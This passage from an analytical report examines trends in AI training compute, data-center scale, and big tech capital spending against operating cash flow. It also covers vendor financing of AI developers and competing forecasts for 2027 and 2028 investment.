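The limit depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to measure. If they improved 2x a year, the best length for a training run would be about 12 months, and at 6x a year it would be under six months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, but its 90% interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it.

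If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 4.2x to 3.0x a year. After five years, the largest run would be about a fifth as large as on the old trend. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either at one site or spread across several, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. The combined performance of those chips would then have to grow 4.2x a year instead of 3.0x, so spending would have to grow faster.

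Companies also have some slack, because from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. But companies use that capacity for experiments and for serving customers, so a larger training run takes chips away from work that earns money or leads to the next model.

### The largest sites are ahead of the 2025 projection

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030. The table compares their projection with the largest data centers Epoch AI has recorded and, for 2028, with the largest planned data center it knows of.

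| Date | Projected computing power (H100-equivalents) | Projected power | Projected hardware cost | Largest recorded or planned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion | 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion | 1.5 million by November 2026 (Colossus 2) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion | 3.7 million planned for January 2028 (Meta's Hyperion) |
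| June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion | None known |

The two sources may convert chips into H100-equivalents differently, but Colossus 2 had passed the figure projected for mid-2027 by November 2026. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, against 2.5x in the projection. (Epoch AI's January estimate for global chip sales was also seven months, but it measured something else.)

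Computing capacity cannot keep doubling every seven months until 2030. Starting from 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a site growing at that rate would reach about 106 million by June 2030. At the efficiency that Pilz and colleagues projected, it would draw nearly 48 GW, about two-thirds of Berkeley Lab's low estimate of 74 GW for all American data centers in 2028.

A slowdown may come much earlier. The seven-month trend would put the record at 6 million in January 2028, but the largest known plan for that month, Hyperion, is 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of almost 11 months. Larger plans could still emerge, but Hyperion appears in Epoch AI's data from December 2024, three years before it is due to reach that size, so a site meant to reach 6 million by January 2028 would probably be visible already.

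Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint, and in early 2025 they knew of no campus larger than 1 GW. If efficiency has improved at the rate they measured, Colossus 2 draws roughly 1.4 GW, so at least one company has found power on that scale. Construction can also run into delays. 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) mentions a report that a gas pipeline for Oracle's data center in New Mexico was behind schedule, though Oracle's finance chief saw no sign that the site itself would be late. According to 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the big technology companies' results, Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because suppliers delivered computing sites late.

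Chip supply looks less restrictive for any single site. Pilz and colleagues calculated that a machine with 2 million chips would take between 1% and 27% of the world's output in 2030. The range is wide because estimates of that output differ twentyfold. Colossus 2 holds less than a tenth of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, while the largest site is growing 3.3x and the largest training runs 5x. Those runs can keep growing faster than sales only by using a larger share of the world's chips or by lasting longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

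### Did spending overtake cash flow?

Companies pay for chips with cash from their customers or money from investors. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, their capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

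| Company | When Epoch AI's trend lines cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | −$5.4 billion (quarter ending in August) |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | Third quarter of 2026 | about −$31.5 billion |

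Capital spending at the five companies overtook their operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), which is within the range of dates Epoch AI gave for different fitting windows. Over the first nine months of 2026, the companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

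This was an easy test, since Epoch AI was forecasting only about a quarter ahead. Its longer forecasts for individual companies did worse. Free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than forecast at Alphabet and four quarters earlier at Meta, although one bad quarter can mislead. Alphabet's third quarter would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion European fine it included. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year, so the companies' combined free cash flow may briefly recover. Over the past twelve months, the four largest spenders still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow, down 70% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

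A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. If it buys $6 billion of servers that last six years, its cash falls by $6 billion at once, but its profit falls by only about $1 billion a year. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis. But they now need outside money to keep increasing their spending, so investors can slow the build-out by refusing to provide it.

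So far investors have been willing to fund this spending. The five companies borrowed $136 billion in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion sale of shares and similar securities in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). The companies have also cut share buybacks, spending $13.6 billion on them in the first nine months of 2026, 83% less than a year before.

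If Epoch AI's two growth rates continued from the 2026 figures, scaled up to a full year, spending would exceed operating cash flow by about $370 billion in 2027 and by more than $1 trillion in 2028. Borrowing at the pace of early 2026 would just cover the first gap but less than half of the second.

If the companies instead let spending grow only as fast as their cash, at 23% a year, compute would keep growing, but more slowly. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 1.5x a year. When spending grows 1.7x a year, new compute therefore grows about 2.5x, which matches the current growth in chip sales. If spending grew 1.23x a year, new compute would grow about 1.8x.

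### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some of the demand for chips comes from companies whose suppliers have invested in them, as Anthropic's cloud suppliers have, and this affects the figures.

Free cash flow leaves out cloud companies' investments in AI developers, even when the developers spend the money on the investors' own cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on that company's cloud. The payment adds $10 billion to the cloud company's free cash flow. The investment takes the same amount out of its cash, but isn't subtracted from free cash flow because it counts as neither an operating cost nor capital expenditure. Cloud companies put $15 billion into Anthropic in May 2026, slightly more than the five companies' total deficit of $14 billion for the first nine months. Not all of that has come back as sales, but the deficit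 would be larger if it included such investments.

The second concerns profit. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice its operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. A higher valuation for Anthropic therefore raises Amazon's reported profit without bringing in cash that could pay for data centers. Such gains can also reverse. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, and its earnings per share were well below analysts' expectations.

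Contracts are also weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue that it has not yet booked, and Oracle has $664 billion. These totals include large orders from AI developers that must still raise much of the money to pay for them. An investor might lend to Oracle because of OpenAI's orders and back OpenAI because of Oracle's new data centers, and so rely on the same contract for both decisions.

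Some AI contracts shift the financing to customers. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter to August, and none required capital from Oracle because customers paid in advance or brought their own hardware, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on the company's earnings call. This reduces Oracle's risk, but the customers still have to find the money.

### What each side expects for 2027 and 2028

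The strongest evidence that investment can sustain the trend is customer demand. Sales at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Microsoft's cloud grew 48% and Google's 103%. Oracle renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired that quarter at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. By contrast, after carriers overbuilt fiber, the price of leasing long-distance lines fell 70% in two years. Oracle has an interest in reporting strong demand, but rising prices for old equipment are hard to explain if there is a glut.

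Forecasters have also tended to underestimate spending. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported a common forecast that the five companies would spend more than $600 billion in 2026. By October 2026, the four largest alone planned to spend $720-740 billion.

Fitzgerald expects those four companies to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. The estimate in 王's report is $1.3 trillion, close to the $1.26 trillion that 70% growth would give for the five. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year would raise its annualized revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion, adding about $74 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second. Amazon plans capital expenditure of $220 billion for 2026, most of it for AWS, so even at that growth rate the investment would take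 several years to pay back. Jassy told investors that Amazon can fund the plan.

The opposing case is that companies are using up future growth by borrowing against it. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post by Dubach that uses figures up to February 2026, compares the spending to a "leveraged buyout of the future". In a leveraged buyout, investors borrow heavily to buy a company and repay the debt from its earnings. The plan fails if the earnings disappoint or take too long, or if borrowing costs rise. The comparison fits Oracle, which has $125 billion of debt and negative free cash flow, better than it fits Microsoft. Microsoft still pays for its data centers with cash from its operations, though it also sold $25 billion of bonds in October 2026.

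Skeptics give fewer dates and figures. Their argument implies that lenders or shareholders will eventually demand a better return, and that spending growth will then fall toward the 23% growth in cash flow, or lower if revenue disappoints. Share prices suggest that some shareholders are already impatient. Alphabet's fell by more than 12% the day after it reported its third-quarter results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that this matters because the boom now depends on capital markets.

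The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. It lists excess capacity among the risks it is watching. On that forecast, the companies will have to keep raising money through 2027, and perhaps 2028, before they can tell whether revenue from customers will cover the cost.

The two cases differ little on 2027 spending, because much of it is already under contract. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than five years of operating cash flow at its third-quarter rate. The difference is larger in 2028, when companies will buy about 6.5 times as much new compute as in 2026 if spending keeps growing 70% a year, but about 3.4 times as much if it grows only as fast as their cash.

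Growth in training compute for the largest models could slow sooner than growth in spending. If the largest run had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, and would reach 1.3 × 10^28 by July 2027 and 6 × 10^28 by July 2028. No known run has reached 10^27, although companies may not have disclosed one that has. If the largest run grows only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 3 × 10^27 in July 2027 and 8 × 10^27 in July 2028.
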